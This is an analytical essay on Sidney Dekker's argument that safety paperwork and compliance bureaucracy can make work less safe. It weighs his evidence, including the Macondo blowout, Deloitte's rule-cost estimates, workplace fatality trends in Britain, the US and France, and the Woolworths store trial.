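# Sidney Dekker's critique of safety bureaucracy: "The Safety Anarchist" and "Compliance Capitalism"

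## How can safety rules and paperwork make work less safe?

Companies that drill for oil, run railways or construct buildings manage danger largely through rules, checklists, risk assessments, injury targets and audits run by specialists they employ. Together these make up a company's safety bureaucracy. In two books, Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and former airline pilot, disputes the usual assumption that more of this bureaucracy means fewer accidents. *The Safety Anarchist* (2017) describes how rules and paperwork can crowd out safety inside an organization, and *Compliance Capitalism* (2021) explains why deregulated markets produce more internal rules.

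Dekker earned two psychology degrees in the Netherlands and, in 1996, a doctorate from Ohio State University in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. He was a professor at Lund University in Sweden, then moved to Griffith University in Brisbane, where he founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab. He recounts in a Risk XXI interview, *Sidney Dekker. L'anarquista de la seguretat* (2019), that shortly after becoming a professor he qualified on the Boeing 737 and flew part-time for an airline out of Copenhagen. In 2012 he coined the name Safety Differently for his alternative, managing safety by building people's capacity to make things go well.

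Compliance means acting as a written rule requires and being able to show it afterwards. A worker can do a job safely and leave no record of it, or tick every box and do the job badly. Safety specialists also distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as the procedure describes it, from work-as-done, the job as people perform it with the tools, weather and deadlines they have that day. Companies mostly measure safety by counting injuries, above all lost time injuries, which are those serious enough to keep someone off work. The count covers slips, cuts and falls well but hardly covers major accident risk, the risk of rare catastrophes such as explosions.

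Many companies have gone further and promised zero harm, a target of no injuries or incidents. In the preface to *The Safety Anarchist*, published in Portuguese as *O anarquista da segurança* (2023), Dekker likens this to a religious promise to abolish suffering. In his comparison, certified safety professionals are the priests, and the prayers are the "take five", a five-point risk checklist that workers complete before a task. Zero harm is hard to fault as a wish, but problems start when it becomes a number that managers are held accountable for.

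### The 2014 paper

In *The bureaucratization of safety*, Dekker (2014) credits safety bureaucracy with reducing harm and bringing standardization, transparency and control. By bureaucratization he means hierarchy, specialized jobs and formal rules, the features the sociologist Max Weber identified a century ago. Weber admired them because an office that applies the same written rule to everyone leaves less room for the whims of kings and clergy. The preface to *O anarquista da segurança* even credits regulation and central control with ending the shocking working conditions of the early industrial age.

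What changed, on Dekker's account, is the amount. He dates the acceleration to the 1970s and names several causes: regulation, liability and insurance arrangements, outsourcing, and technology for surveillance and data storage. Outsourcing adds paper because a client who no longer supervises the work wants documents from every contractor instead. Technology adds it because recording and storing have become cheap. (The market pressures behind all this are the subject of his later book.)

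The paper lists many side effects of safety bureaucracy. Each new safety initiative yields less than the one before. Administrative work creates demand for more administrative work, which Dekker calls bureaucratic entrepreneurism, and the rules grow petty. Information gets stuck within departments and ranks, a problem known as structural secrecy, so nobody sees the whole of a risk. People play "numbers games" with the statistics. The system fails to predict unexpected events and creates some new safety problems, while workers lose freedom and the organization becomes less able to innovate.

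### How the harm arises

*The Safety Anarchist* explains these side effects mostly through stories. Dekker set out the steps more plainly two years earlier in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, a review of the safety literature written with Corrie Pitzer, a safety consultant. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) ask why accident rates have levelled off in many industries and why disasters still surprise companies with excellent records.

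The person who writes a procedure does so before the job begins, usually at a desk, and cannot foresee every situation in which people will use it. Workers therefore have to judge whether it fits and how to adapt it. In some cases, strict compliance has even led to deaths. A manager who knows only the procedure sees an adaptation as a violation and tightens the rule. That leaves less room for judgment the next time and gives workers a reason to keep quiet about the adjustments they still have to make. Dekker and Pitzer point out that investigators nearly always find broken rules after an accident, but would also find them on uneventful days if they looked.

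In the second chapter of *O anarquista da segurança*, a railway station employee comes upon a small fire, stops a train from coming in, puts out the flame and goes on running her station without ticking anything on a five-step risk card. The rules required her to evacuate the whole station and call the fire brigade. The example depends on the fire staying small. At King's Cross station in London in 1987, an escalator fire that looked minor at first killed 31 people. Dekker does acknowledge that experts misjudge. In a 2014 article, reprinted as InsuranceNewsNet's *Employees*, he cites research in which continued success persuaded experts that they had found a risk-free way of working. Dekker and Pitzer also accept that the checklist surgical teams run through before an operation has improved patient safety, and they attribute this to the relative calm of that moment. So the claim is that written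 rules suit stable, familiar tasks but work badly where conditions keep changing.

Counting injuries does a different kind of damage by giving workers a reason to hide them. *The Safety Anarchist* opens in "Paradise Camp", a miners' residence that Dekker assembled from three real workplaces. A sign at the gate shows 297 days without an injury. The day before the count began, a miner in flip-flops dropped a shampoo bottle on his toe. Management now requires steel-capped boots everywhere in the camp, including on the way to the shower, and no one has reported an injured toe since. Many of the miners have toenail fungus, which is not counted because it is classed as a condition. They also carry homemade first aid kits in hip packs and treat their cuts in the men's toilets, where no supervisor will see.

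Dekker anticipates the complaint that this is a straw man and replies that every rule and reaction in it is real. Even if that is true, a composite of three sites cannot show how common such places are. Dekker and Pitzer also quote a more sober source, a study by the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Experts and industry officials told the agency that programs which reward low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. The agency found little research on the question, so this is informed opinion more than measurement. Still, when bonuses, contracts and promotions depend on an injury count, people have an obvious incentive to manipulate it. In *O que é medido é manipulado* (2023), the book's fifth chapter, Dekker repeats a colleague in the oil business who told him that only one figure matters in the end, the "looking good index". In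 the most macabre case in the 2015 review, companies flew the bodies of dead workers back to the contractor's home country to keep them out of the statistics.

When reports are suppressed, managers lose information about where the danger lies and rely on documents instead. An organization tends to regard a risk as under control once it has a completed audit, a probability calculation or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Dekker and Pitzer think many of these are fantasy documents, meaning plans and assessments that present a risk as controlled without showing that it is. Such a document can mislead without containing a lie, because it describes a changing operation at one moment, leaves out much of the detail, and goes out of date while people continue to cite it. An emergency plan that nobody has tried under realistic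 conditions would be a typical example. The danger is that people feel they have dealt with the hazard once they have finished the document.

Good safety figures and complete paperwork then make people confident. After several good years they credit their own competence and procedures, and find it hard to believe a warning of something unprecedented. Dekker and Pitzer list companies that reported high levels of safety before a disaster: BP at its Texas City refinery, where 15 people died in 2005; the West Fertilizer Company, where 15 died in 2013; and the railway whose train derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47. Many other companies must have had equally good figures and no disaster, but the list leaves them out, so it can't show how much good figures add to the danger. Dekker also makes a stronger statistical claim, that low injury counts go together with more deaths. Whether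 that is true depends on the injury data.

Dekker argues that companies keep producing documents that tell them little because the documents help them defend themselves after an accident. If the worker had completed the take five card, the employer can argue that everyone took reasonable precautions. If the worker had left it half empty, the employer can blame the worker. The card helps the company in both cases, whether or not it made the task safer. Yet Dekker also told Risk XXI that internal rules increase a company's exposure, because a lawyer can always find one that the company failed to follow. These claims can both be true if each form helps in a particular case but the accumulated paperwork increases the company's liability. Companies would then have less legal protection than they think.

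### BP before Macondo

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, 11 people died, and one of the largest oil spills in history followed. Dekker often discusses this case, which illustrates most of the steps above.

The rig had many rules, including ones about holding the handrail on the stairs and carrying coffee only in a cup with a lid, according to the preface of *O anarquista da segurança*. *The Safety Anarchist* quotes a *Fortune* investigation that found BP had similar prohibitions across the company and tied part of its executives' bonuses to personal-injury figures. The injury rate fell steeply. But the reporters observed that safety in the energy business comes down to keeping hydrocarbons inside a pipe or a tank, which a count of slips and falls does not measure.

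In 2008, two years before the blowout, BP itself warned that it had "too many risk processes", which had become "too complicated and ...". Yet the blowout followed six years of supposedly incident-free and injury-free performance, according to Dekker and Pitzer, who argue that such years create a collective sense of invulnerability.

Senior visitors were on the rig that day. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later judged that something was going seriously wrong in front of them during a pressure test, and that they turned away without looking further. Dekker and Pitzer quote his judgment as an example of hindsight bias, since it is easy to say what the visitors should have noticed once one knows that the rig exploded. The same warning applies to Dekker and Pitzer's own reading, because knowing how the six quiet years ended makes them look like complacency.

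The BP case shows that a company can have a good injury record while a catastrophe is developing, and the 2008 warning is good evidence that an organization can produce more risk paperwork than it can use. The case does not show that coffee lids or a bonus formula caused the blowout. Someone could accept all of this and still conclude that BP needed stricter rules about wells and fewer about stairs. The case also adds little to the argument about liability, which rests on checklists in other workplaces.

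### Seeing work from the office

Dekker uses the work of the political scientist James C. Scott to explain why intelligent people build these systems despite their poor results. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examined why grand government schemes to improve society so often failed. In the acknowledgments of *O anarquista da segurança* (Dekker, 2023), he thanks Bob Wears, a physician and safety researcher, for introducing him to both Scott and anarchism.

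Scott calls the ideology behind those schemes authoritarian high modernism. It combines great confidence that science and planning can improve every part of life with a readiness to impose the plan from above. Dekker devotes his third chapter to it (*Alto modernismo autoritário* in the 2023 translation). He writes that such a scheme requires a standard to which everyone must conform, a central authority with the power to enforce it, and "synoptic legibility", which means the authority can see the state of the whole at a glance. He uses Scott's example of the nineteenth-century French education minister who could look at his watch and know which page of Virgil every schoolboy in the Empire was copying.

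To make work legible in this way, someone has to break it into steps and list them in order on a checklist or an audit sheet. Dekker, following Scott, compares the result to a map. Every map omits things, which is a fault only when its purpose requires them. A checklist omits experience, intuition, a glance between colleagues and the feel of a tool, because none of these can be reduced to a box to tick. It may be excellent for showing a court that the employer took precautions, but it may leave out what is important for keeping people alive. Since the people who write the checklist also have power over the people who do the work, the work begins to change to fit the checklist.

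Dekker saw this happen in a university. He sat on a committee that had to assess "Mick", an Indigenous lecturer. Students loved Mick, who taught mostly one to one, outside timetabled hours. For three years running, he had not submitted the full paperwork for his annual review. Dekker asked the committee to allow for a way of teaching that the form could not record. His colleagues, including a human rights lawyer, replied that the same obligations apply to everyone and that an exception would be discriminatory. They rated Mick's performance unacceptable. Dekker tells the story as a defeat for humanity, but the lawyer had a point, because a uniform record protects people who have no friend on the committee. In a factory, it also lets an inspector who could not operate a machine see that its guard is missing.

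In 2018, Andrew Rae and colleagues, including Dekker, defined safety clutter as the procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual operation safer. They distinguished three types: duplication, generalization and over-specification. Duplication occurs when, for example, two forms record the same hazard. Generalization occurs when a rule that makes sense in one place spreads to others where it does not. At Paradise Camp, the mine's rule on working at height requires a tennis umpire to wear a fall-protection harness because the seat of his chair is 8 feet 2 inches from the ground. Over-specification means giving more detail than the task needs. Under this definition, a form can satisfy an insurer and still be clutter if it does not make the work safer. It is much harder to judge whether a precaution against an explosion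 is clutter than whether the umpire's harness is, because most sites will have no explosion with or without the precaution.

### Anarchism, and the way out

Dekker distinguishes anarchism from anarchy, which is disorder without leaders. Anarchism is a body of ideas, developed by Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin among others, about how people can cooperate voluntarily and as equals. Applied to safety, it means that workers coordinate with their peers across departments, the organization defers to those who know the job, and people may depart from a routine that no longer serves its purpose. Rules remain, but people use their own judgment within reasonable agreements, which Dekker called "freedom in a frame" in an interview with Risk XXI.

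In the preface to *O anarquista da segurança*, Dekker rejects deregulation for its own sake and partly blames it for the 2014 chemical spill into the Elk River in West Virginia. He writes warmly of Sweden, where he lived for years and found the state present everywhere but not oppressive. He also concedes that groups without a hierarchy tend to divide into those with more voice and those with less, that innovations harden into new standards, and that social pressure can keep outdated expertise in place. The remaining dispute is over where to set the limits on workers' discretion. Dekker says this depends on the kind of problem and on one's appetite for risk, which is sensible but will not settle many arguments between a site manager and a regulator.

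The last chapter of the book, "Ways out", offers these remedies:

- Tell stories about how the work goes, instead of numbing one another with figures.
- Investigate successes as well as failures, to learn what people already do to prevent accidents.
- Tidy up the bureaucracy. The preface spells this out as removing duplicate procedures and cutting unnecessary paperwork.
- Run "micro-experiments", small trials in which failure does little harm, and preferably compare units that drop some rules with units that keep them.

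The micro-experiments have two precedents. In the Dutch town of Drachten, a traffic engineer removed signals, controls and rules from a busy junction so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians had to pay attention to one another, and other European towns copied the design. In a trial at the supermarket chain Woolworths, Dekker's team removed the company's own safety procedures from a group of stores.

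The preface also advises giving workers autonomy in how they carry out a task, connecting experts who would never otherwise meet, and being honest about whom the paperwork protects. The 2015 review, addressed to industry, proposes that organizations give someone the authority and resources to challenge accepted views of risk, and that managers keep discussing risk when everything looks safe. Dekker told Risk XXI that none of this will work while boards hold managers to account for low injury numbers. He wants boards to judge managers by what they do to strengthen the capacities of their people, teams and processes. A board that takes this advice will soon want a record of capacity, and managers can manipulate that record as easily as an injury count.

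## Why did deregulation leave workers with more rules?

Since the 1980s many governments have sold state companies, cut inspectorates' budgets and left the details of safety to industry. In *Compliance Capitalism*, Dekker argues that workers have ended up with more rules, and that much of the increase comes from companies and the businesses around them. He blames neoliberalism, his term for the policies of privatization, deregulation and free markets dominant over the same period.

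The book begins with Dekker's summer job in 1986, when he was 16 and held a mirror on a pole for surveyors of the Netherlands Railways, then a semi-government organization. When they worked near the line, one person watched for trains and shouted "treintje!" ("little train"), and everyone stepped aside. One crew measured for about half an hour a day and spent much of the rest of the day playing football. The railway has since closed its surveying department and now hires contractors, and Dekker admits that such crews made outsourcing look reasonable.

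About ten years later, Dekker was an assistant professor in Sweden, in a post sponsored by the civil aviation inspectorate. The inspectorate had less money than before, and computers had made aircraft much harder to inspect, so it moved to *systemtillsyn*, or system oversight. Operators now had to show that they had processes for checking themselves, and inspectors sampled those processes. But the inspectors had trained on component parts and did not know how to inspect a system. They were suspicious of an incident reporting system that contained no incidents, and also of one that contained too many. Operators were unsure what would satisfy the inspectors, so they sent more paper than the inspectorate could make sense of, and deregulation, in Dekker's words, "became overregulation".

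### Three levels

Dekker divides his explanation into a macro level ("sell out and pull out"), a meso level ("mistrust and monitor") and a micro level ("audit and cash in"). Most of the steps come from the book's opening chapter and his 2020 journal article *Safety after neoliberalism*.

At the macro level, a government sells a company or stops providing a service, and shrinks the regulator. It also replaces detailed rules with functional ones, which set a goal and leave the method to the company. A functional rule might require a shipping company to have a safety management system that suits its ships, and the state then checks that the system exists. The government saves money and hands responsibility to the company, which has to write the detailed rules itself and prove that they are adequate. Dekker calls this a displacement of rulemaking, documentation and inspection, which the reformers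 had expected to reduce.

The meso level concerns organizations dealing with one another at arm's length. A railway can supervise surveyors it employs, but if it buys surveying from another company, it has to specify the work in writing and check the result. Clients therefore set rules, processes and metrics that a contractor must satisfy before starting work on their sites. This gives the client control over people it does not employ, and evidence of care if one of them gets hurt. A contractor with five clients may have to satisfy five sets of rules. Company boards have a similar motive. Dekker notes that directors typically face liability under hundreds of laws, and that lawyers advise them to reduce their exposure by adding internal rules. Some of the responsibility then moves down to the workers, who have to follow those rules and take the blame when they don't.

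At the micro level, other businesses sell proof of compliance. The 2020 article lists auditing, training, accreditation, consultancy and the "pre-qualification" of contractors. Dekker recalls that in Sweden, people who "traded in anxiety" benefited most. They sold bigger safety management systems than their clients needed, because a big system would at least include the necessary parts. The client then had to maintain the system or pay the seller to do it.

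In *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and two colleagues, one of them Dekker, looked for such pressures in two industries with fairly simple functional rules on safety management. They used interviews from 2017 with 35 people at Norwegian salmon farming companies and 10 navigators of coastal cargo ships. They identified three mechanisms: companies turn practical work into auditable documents, managers fear liability, and auditors prefer standardized systems they recognize.

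Shipping companies with thin margins buy the cheapest system likely to pass an audit, often one written for a large offshore vessel. One chief officer's ship had to replace its simple sheets with 23 binders. When an auditor records a fault, the easiest way to close the case is often to add a procedure. On the fish farms, insurers and private certifiers audit more often and in more detail than the state does. A manager there said "one gets hung" if something goes wrong in a task that has no procedure.

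These interviews are the most direct evidence for the meso and micro levels, because the interviewees explain who asks for the paperwork and why. But Størkersen and colleagues used only the remarks about overregulation, and acknowledge that this skews the material. One farm manager thought the frequent private audits made his crew practise small things they would otherwise forget. Everyone in the sample worked under functional rules, so the interviews can't show whether detailed state rules would have produced less paperwork. It is also debatable whether this was deregulation, since the state had introduced a new duty to have a safety management system.

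### The Wyoming coal mines

Dekker illustrates the change over time with coal mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, where the anthropologist Jessica Smith Rolston studied miners. Veterans told her that they had no paperwork in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Managers and operators worked out together how to train people and keep them safe. Then other companies bought the mines and began setting policies from the boardroom, the most significant of which concerned safety.

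Some crews avoided the official safety systems. They saw themselves as a family who looked after one another, and understood the safety programmes in those terms. Managers eventually adopted the language of family too, which helped them keep workers during a labour shortage and distance themselves from an industry known for conflict. The mines maintained enviable safety records.

The case fits the meso level well, since a distant owner cannot know the crews and has reason to want one written policy for all of them. It offers little support for the macro level, because nobody in the story privatizes a state mine or withdraws an inspector, and a growing company might have adopted the same policies under any government. The account of the early years also relies on people's memories of their youth.

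### The 60 per cent figure

Dekker writes in the 2020 article that about 60 per cent of rules in "one western country" come from industry and 40 per cent from government. The country is Australia, and his source is *Get Out of Your Own Way*, a 2014 Deloitte report by Saines and six colleagues.

Deloitte put the annual cost of administering and complying with rules at A$250 billion, according to InDaily's *Rules eat up $250 billion a year in profit and productivity* (2014). Rules that businesses impose on themselves accounted for A$155 billion of this, and public sector rules for A$95 billion. Businesses' own rules therefore made up 62 per cent of the cost, which is almost certainly where Dekker's figure comes from, but he presents it as a share of the number of rules. The two shares can differ widely because some rules cost much more to comply with than others.

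The claim that compliance costs up to 10 per cent of GDP probably has the same origin. In a one-page summary, *Get out of your own way* (2014), Deloitte puts the cost of all rules at 16 per cent of the economy's resources, and 62 per cent of that is about 10 per cent. An Australian Senate committee, in its report on red tape, quotes a separate estimate of 10 per cent from the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank. That estimate covers output lost to red tape, including businesses that people never start, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

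The estimate of private costs relies on a survey of 137 businesses, according to SmartCompany. Managers and senior executives said they spent 8.9 hours a week complying with their company's own rules, and other staff said they spent 6.4 hours. Deloitte put the cost of compliance at A$134 billion and added A$21 billion for administering the rules. The survey is small for an estimate about a whole economy, and people may find it hard to separate the time they spend following rules from the time they spend on the job itself. Many of the rules concern finance, information technology and personnel. One company made its drivers return to the depot after each shift to hand in their mobile phones.

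Deloitte also sells advice to businesses, so it belongs to the market that Dekker describes at the micro level. Still, the report is decent evidence that self-imposed rules are expensive. According to SmartCompany, the main reasons it gives for adopting them include reducing corporate risk, improving health and safety and matching best practice. But the report covers one country and had no earlier cost estimate for comparison, so it can't show whether deregulation increased the burden.

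The reaction to the report illustrates how governments could have missed the growth of private rules, a question Dekker devotes a chapter to. A government that wants to cut red tape usually counts only its own rules. Australia was holding parliamentary "repeal days" in 2014, and the minister who launched the report boasted of the thousands of pages they had removed. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at the launch of the Deloitte Access Economics 'Unleashing Productivity' report* (2014), he said he was "quite surprised" that the private sector might be the largest source of growth in rules. He then returned to the government's plans for cutting public rules.

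### Why Dekker does not want plain deregulation

If deregulation produces paperwork, removing more public rules is a poor remedy, and Dekker thinks it can also introduce new risks. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Dekker expects the agency to become more independent again.

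He also cites a study by Robert Blanton and Dursun Peksen, who compared economic globalization with major industrial accidents in about 130 countries from 1971 to 2012. More globalized economies were more likely to have accidents. The association was stronger for policies, such as removing barriers to trade and capital, than for the amount of trade and investment. Democracies, and countries with more freedom of speech, had fewer accidents. These correlations between countries support Dekker's warning about weak states, but they concern explosions and collapses, and the study did not measure whether open markets create internal rules.

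Regulators often ask whether a company follows the procedures it wrote for itself. Dekker wants them to ask instead whether the company's people, processes and systems have the capacities that make work go well. Following the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, he names four in the book: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. A regulator might ask how a crew found out about a change in conditions last month and what it did next. Companies would also need a new way to prove in court that they had taken care, or their lawyers would keep asking for forms. In 2021, Dekker and Michael Tooma, a lawyer who has written on such proof, proposed a "capacity index" to replace measures based on incidents.

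However, Sweden had already tried something close to this. System oversight asked operators to show that they could control their own risks, and they responded by sending large numbers of documents to inspectors who did not know what to look for. Dekker would answer that those inspectors were still examining parts, and that nobody had yet said which capacities mattered. He may be right, but the reform then depends on well-trained inspectors with time to watch people work, which costs money.

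### Is neoliberalism the cause?

Liability law could explain much of the growth in rules even if the state had not withdrawn. Haugh (2017), in *The Criminalization of Compliance*, describes corporate compliance as a multi-billion-dollar effort to avoid investigation and prosecution. Van Rooij and Sokol, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, connect codes of conduct, compliance officers and training programmes with laws such as the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines of 1991. The anthropologist Steven Sampson, in *The "Right Way"*, traces the ethics and compliance officer to American regulation, anti-bribery enforcement and corruption scandals. These works are mostly about corporate crime, but in all of them companies write rules because the state has become more threatening.

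Cheap data storage and communication may also explain the growth in rules. *Compliance Capitalism* reprints a complaint by an airline pilot, De Wannemacker, that the rules of his job had easily doubled in 23 years. He mentions a weekly torrent of company notes, "effortlessly sent to you by digital means". A manager who had to print and post each note would presumably send fewer, whoever owned the airline.

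The dates do not settle whether neoliberalism caused the growth in rules. Dekker's 2014 paper put the acceleration of safety bureaucracy in the 1970s, before the neoliberal period as he defines it, whereas Sampson wrote in 2023 that formal compliance regimes in private firms had emerged only in the past two decades. Richardson and Kolding (2014), who worked on the Deloitte survey report, write that public sector employees spend the most time on self-imposed rules, followed by employees of privately owned businesses and then those of listed companies. If markets were the main cause, the public sector would be unlikely to come first, although governments have adopted many targets and audits from business.

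Dekker can reply that liability and insurance belong to his explanation, because courts and insurers take over when the state stops inspecting. This is plausible for the fish farms, but if every source of paperwork counts as neoliberal, no observation could show that neoliberalism was not responsible. A test would need to compare similar companies with the same technology and liability law, some in privatized industries and some not. Dekker concedes in the 2020 article that few studies directly address safety management outside neoliberal governance. Størkersen and colleagues conclude that deregulation influences their three mechanisms, which also rest "to a large degree" on other traditions, including bureaucracy and the wish to control work.

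Other scholars had noticed the paradox long before Dekker. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote of an "audit explosion" in 1994 and developed the idea in *The Audit Society*. According to Størkersen and colleagues, Power argues that organizations reshape their work to make it measurable, as auditing requires, at the expense of trust and autonomy. His account covers most of what Dekker describes at the micro level. According to Fajgenbaum in *Audit Culture*, the anthropologist David Graeber also argued that bureaucracy had spread under neoliberalism.

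The political scientist Steven Vogel explained the macro-level change differently in *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996). He argued that governments that open an industry to competition usually have to write new rules to make the competition work. Braithwaite (2008), in *Regulatory Capitalism*, goes further and rejects the idea that the state pulled out. The state ran fewer things and regulated more of them, while private regulation grew faster still. In the book's foreword, David Levi-Faur reports a count of regulatory agencies in 16 sectors of 49 countries. Governments created fewer than five a year from the 1960s to the 1980s, and more than 20 a year from the 1990s to 2002. A new agency may be small, or replace a department that did the same work, but the count is still hard to reconcile with a general retreat, and "sell out" describes the period better than "pull out". Australia, the country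 behind Dekker's 60 per cent, had some 85,000 federal regulations in 2014, according to the Parliament of Australia.

The sociologist Paul du Gay argues against hostility to bureaucracy as such. *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) defends officials who apply rules impartially and keep personal enthusiasms out of the job, and it criticizes reforms that wanted civil servants to behave like entrepreneurs. On this view, a public inspectorate with fixed duties is a moral achievement worth protecting, even if the consultants' paperwork should go. Dekker's 2020 article cites the book only in passing, for a point about liability, and does not answer its argument.

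## Does the evidence show that less paperwork makes work safer?

Dekker thinks deaths at work have stopped falling, as we would expect if companies have added safety paperwork for forty years and most of it does little good. In his 2020 article, he writes that British deaths have "lingered" between 0.45 and 1 per 100,000 workers a year since the 1980s. He puts the American rate at 4 to 6 over two decades, and French deaths at 600 to 700 a year from the late 1980s to 2016.

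### Have deaths stopped falling?

Dekker's British range runs from 1 down to 0.45, a fall of more than half, so it does not describe a plateau. He supports the plateau claim with a 2018 remark by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, that deaths had been "broadly level in recent years", but this does not cover the 1980s or 1990s. HSE's long-run figures, in *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), show that accidents killed 495 workers in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26. The latest rate, 0.37 per 100,000, is below the bottom of Dekker's range. HSE has also revised its model of the trend. It used to call recent years "broadly flat" and now says that the decline has slowed.

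None of this proves that the paperwork saved lives. The death rate in British farming, forestry and fishing is 21 times the average for all industries, so a country's workplace death rate will fall when people move from dangerous industries into offices, even if no workplace becomes safer.

The American plateau is real but more recent than Dekker suggests. The rate of fatal work injuries was 3.4 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2015, 3.7 in 2022 and 3.3 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). All three figures are below his range of 4 to 6, and a drop from 6 to 4 would itself be a fall of a third. The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends*, which excludes homicides and suicides, gives a rate of 2.9 for 2024, a level last reached in 2013.

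The French figures fit Dekker's argument best. Accidents at work killed 764 people in 2024, five more than the year before, according to *Accidents du travail* (2025), a statement by the trade union Solidaires. Koussa, in *France*, cites another union, the CGT, for a figure of 783 in 2025. DREETS Occitanie (2025), a regional labour authority, also describes a large fall over recent decades followed by a plateau. But Dekker uses the number of deaths for France, and a steady number in a growing workforce means a falling rate. The French and British levels are also not comparable. The insurer Assurance Maladie covers about 20.8 million employees, which gives a rate of 3.7 deaths per 100,000 for 2024, ten times Britain's, but part of the gap comes from what each country counts. In the Paris region, the 2024 deaths included 45 on the road and 28 from sudden illness, according to the regional insurer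 Cramif (2026). Britain's HSE leaves out road accidents and most deaths from natural causes.

In a footnote, Dekker concedes that other explanations are possible. Progress may have a natural limit as industries get safer, partly because the accidents that remain in complex systems are increasingly random. He answers that people committed to a "vision zero" deny any such limit, but their commitment is not evidence, and Dekker himself criticizes the goal of zero harm. He also contrasts the years when deaths stayed flat with the post-war decades of big government and strong unions, when French deaths fell from over 2,000 in 1956 to below 1,000 in the early 1980s. But it is easier to halve a toll of 2,000 than one of 700, and Britain made much of its progress after 1981, when Dekker says deregulation and internal rules were spreading.

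### Do fewer reported injuries mean more deaths?

Dekker goes further on his website, writing that an excellent record on minor events tends to increase the risk of deaths and disasters. His main evidence is a 1998 Finnish study by Saloniemi and Oksanen, which covered construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. Dekker and Pitzer report a correlation of −0.82 between the incident rate and deaths. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is a strong tendency for one to rise as the other falls. They conclude that the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its fatality rate.

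The study almost certainly compared years, not sites. Very few building sites have a death in a given period, so site-by-site figures would be mostly zeros and could not produce a correlation that strong, while national totals for 15 years easily could. If it did compare years, the study shows that Finland had fewer deaths in years with more reported incidents, but it does not show whether a site with few reported incidents is dangerous.

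With 15 data points, several explanations are possible. Business cycles affect both figures, because firms in a boom hire inexperienced people and rush them, while workers in a slump may not report an injury for fear of losing their jobs. Long-term trends alone could also explain the pattern. If machinery improved while workers became more willing to report small injuries, deaths would fall and recorded incidents would rise without either affecting the other.

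Underreporting is the explanation that best supports Dekker, since a sprained wrist is much easier to hide than a death. He cites the Finnish study in a passage about underreporting in his 2020 article. Dekker and Pitzer also cite research that found passengers ran a higher risk of dying on airlines that reported fewer incidents. An airline whose crews report freely will record more incidents and probably understand its problems better. A low count is therefore a poor sign of safety, but this does not mean that preventing cuts and sprains makes an explosion more likely, as a reader might conclude from the sentence on the website.

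British construction provides a closer test of zero harm. *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared serious accidents on large contractors' projects with and without zero policies. Workers under a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. Companies can't easily hide such accidents, so this result is more useful than any comparison of minor injuries. But companies choose their own policies, and those with the most dangerous projects may be the most eager to announce a zero target. Deaths are also so rare that a few accidents could reverse a slight difference. The study provides weak evidence that zero targets cause serious accidents and none that they prevent them.

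### The Woolworths trial

Researchers from Dekker's laboratory removed paperwork at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, to see what would happen. The company's safety figures had not improved for five years. Oberg ran the trial for her doctorate, with Dekker as her principal supervisor, and describes it in *The Woolworths Project*, a report to the company.

After a pilot in seven stores, the researchers divided 30 stores in Queensland into three groups of ten and followed them for 12 months from September 2015. One group carried on as before. In the second, the researchers removed every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require, then left the store managers to handle safety themselves. The third group dropped the same rules, but its managers also attended three workshops on Safety Differently and followed a programme for managing the change.

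Much of what the stores could drop was in the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, team talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Managers could keep any part they found useful, but 19 of the 20 stores stopped using the pack. Employees in the trial stores rated their managers higher on giving people responsibility and building their skills. Those in the workshop group also felt more in control of safety than employees in the other two groups.

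Oberg reports that lost time injuries fell significantly only in the workshop group, not in the stores that just dropped the rules. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred (p = .03). The difference was 0.86 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually regard as large.

This is encouraging for Safety Differently, but the trial can't show that removing the rules did any good. No group attended the workshops while keeping its rules, so the workshops alone might have achieved the same result. The report also doesn't mention random assignment, and the stores in each group tend to be near one another, so a local difference could have affected a whole group. There were also few lost time injuries. The report's chart of them goes up only to three, presumably an average per store, so a handful of injuries could account for much of the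 change.

Oberg thinks the trial probably caused the reduction, but writes that the finding does not prove it. Extra attention might have made people more careful, but she replies that all three groups had the same research activities. However, only one group had the workshops, which also gave people a good deal of attention. She also considers whether the stores in that group simply reported fewer accidents, and answers that any such change was "not noticeably observable". This is weak reassurance, especially since the founder of her laboratory argues that injury counts invite manipulation. Woolworths, which paid for Oberg's scholarship, had commissioned a test of its own system. It had no obvious reason to want a particular answer, but neither the company nor her supervisor was disinterested.

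Better equipment and quicker repairs may also explain the trial stores' results, since both would reduce injuries whether or not anyone filled in the safety pack. Managers in those stores thought that head office had begun to answer their requests for repairs and equipment sooner. One store had identified its badly made box cutters as a serious hazard and got to try different knives. A manager wanted to know why it had taken a university study to get equipment replaced. Across all 30 stores, many complaints were about maintenance. Staff at one store reported a leaking produce cabinet on a Friday and again on the Sunday and Monday. A customer slipped on the Monday night, and the technician came on the Tuesday.

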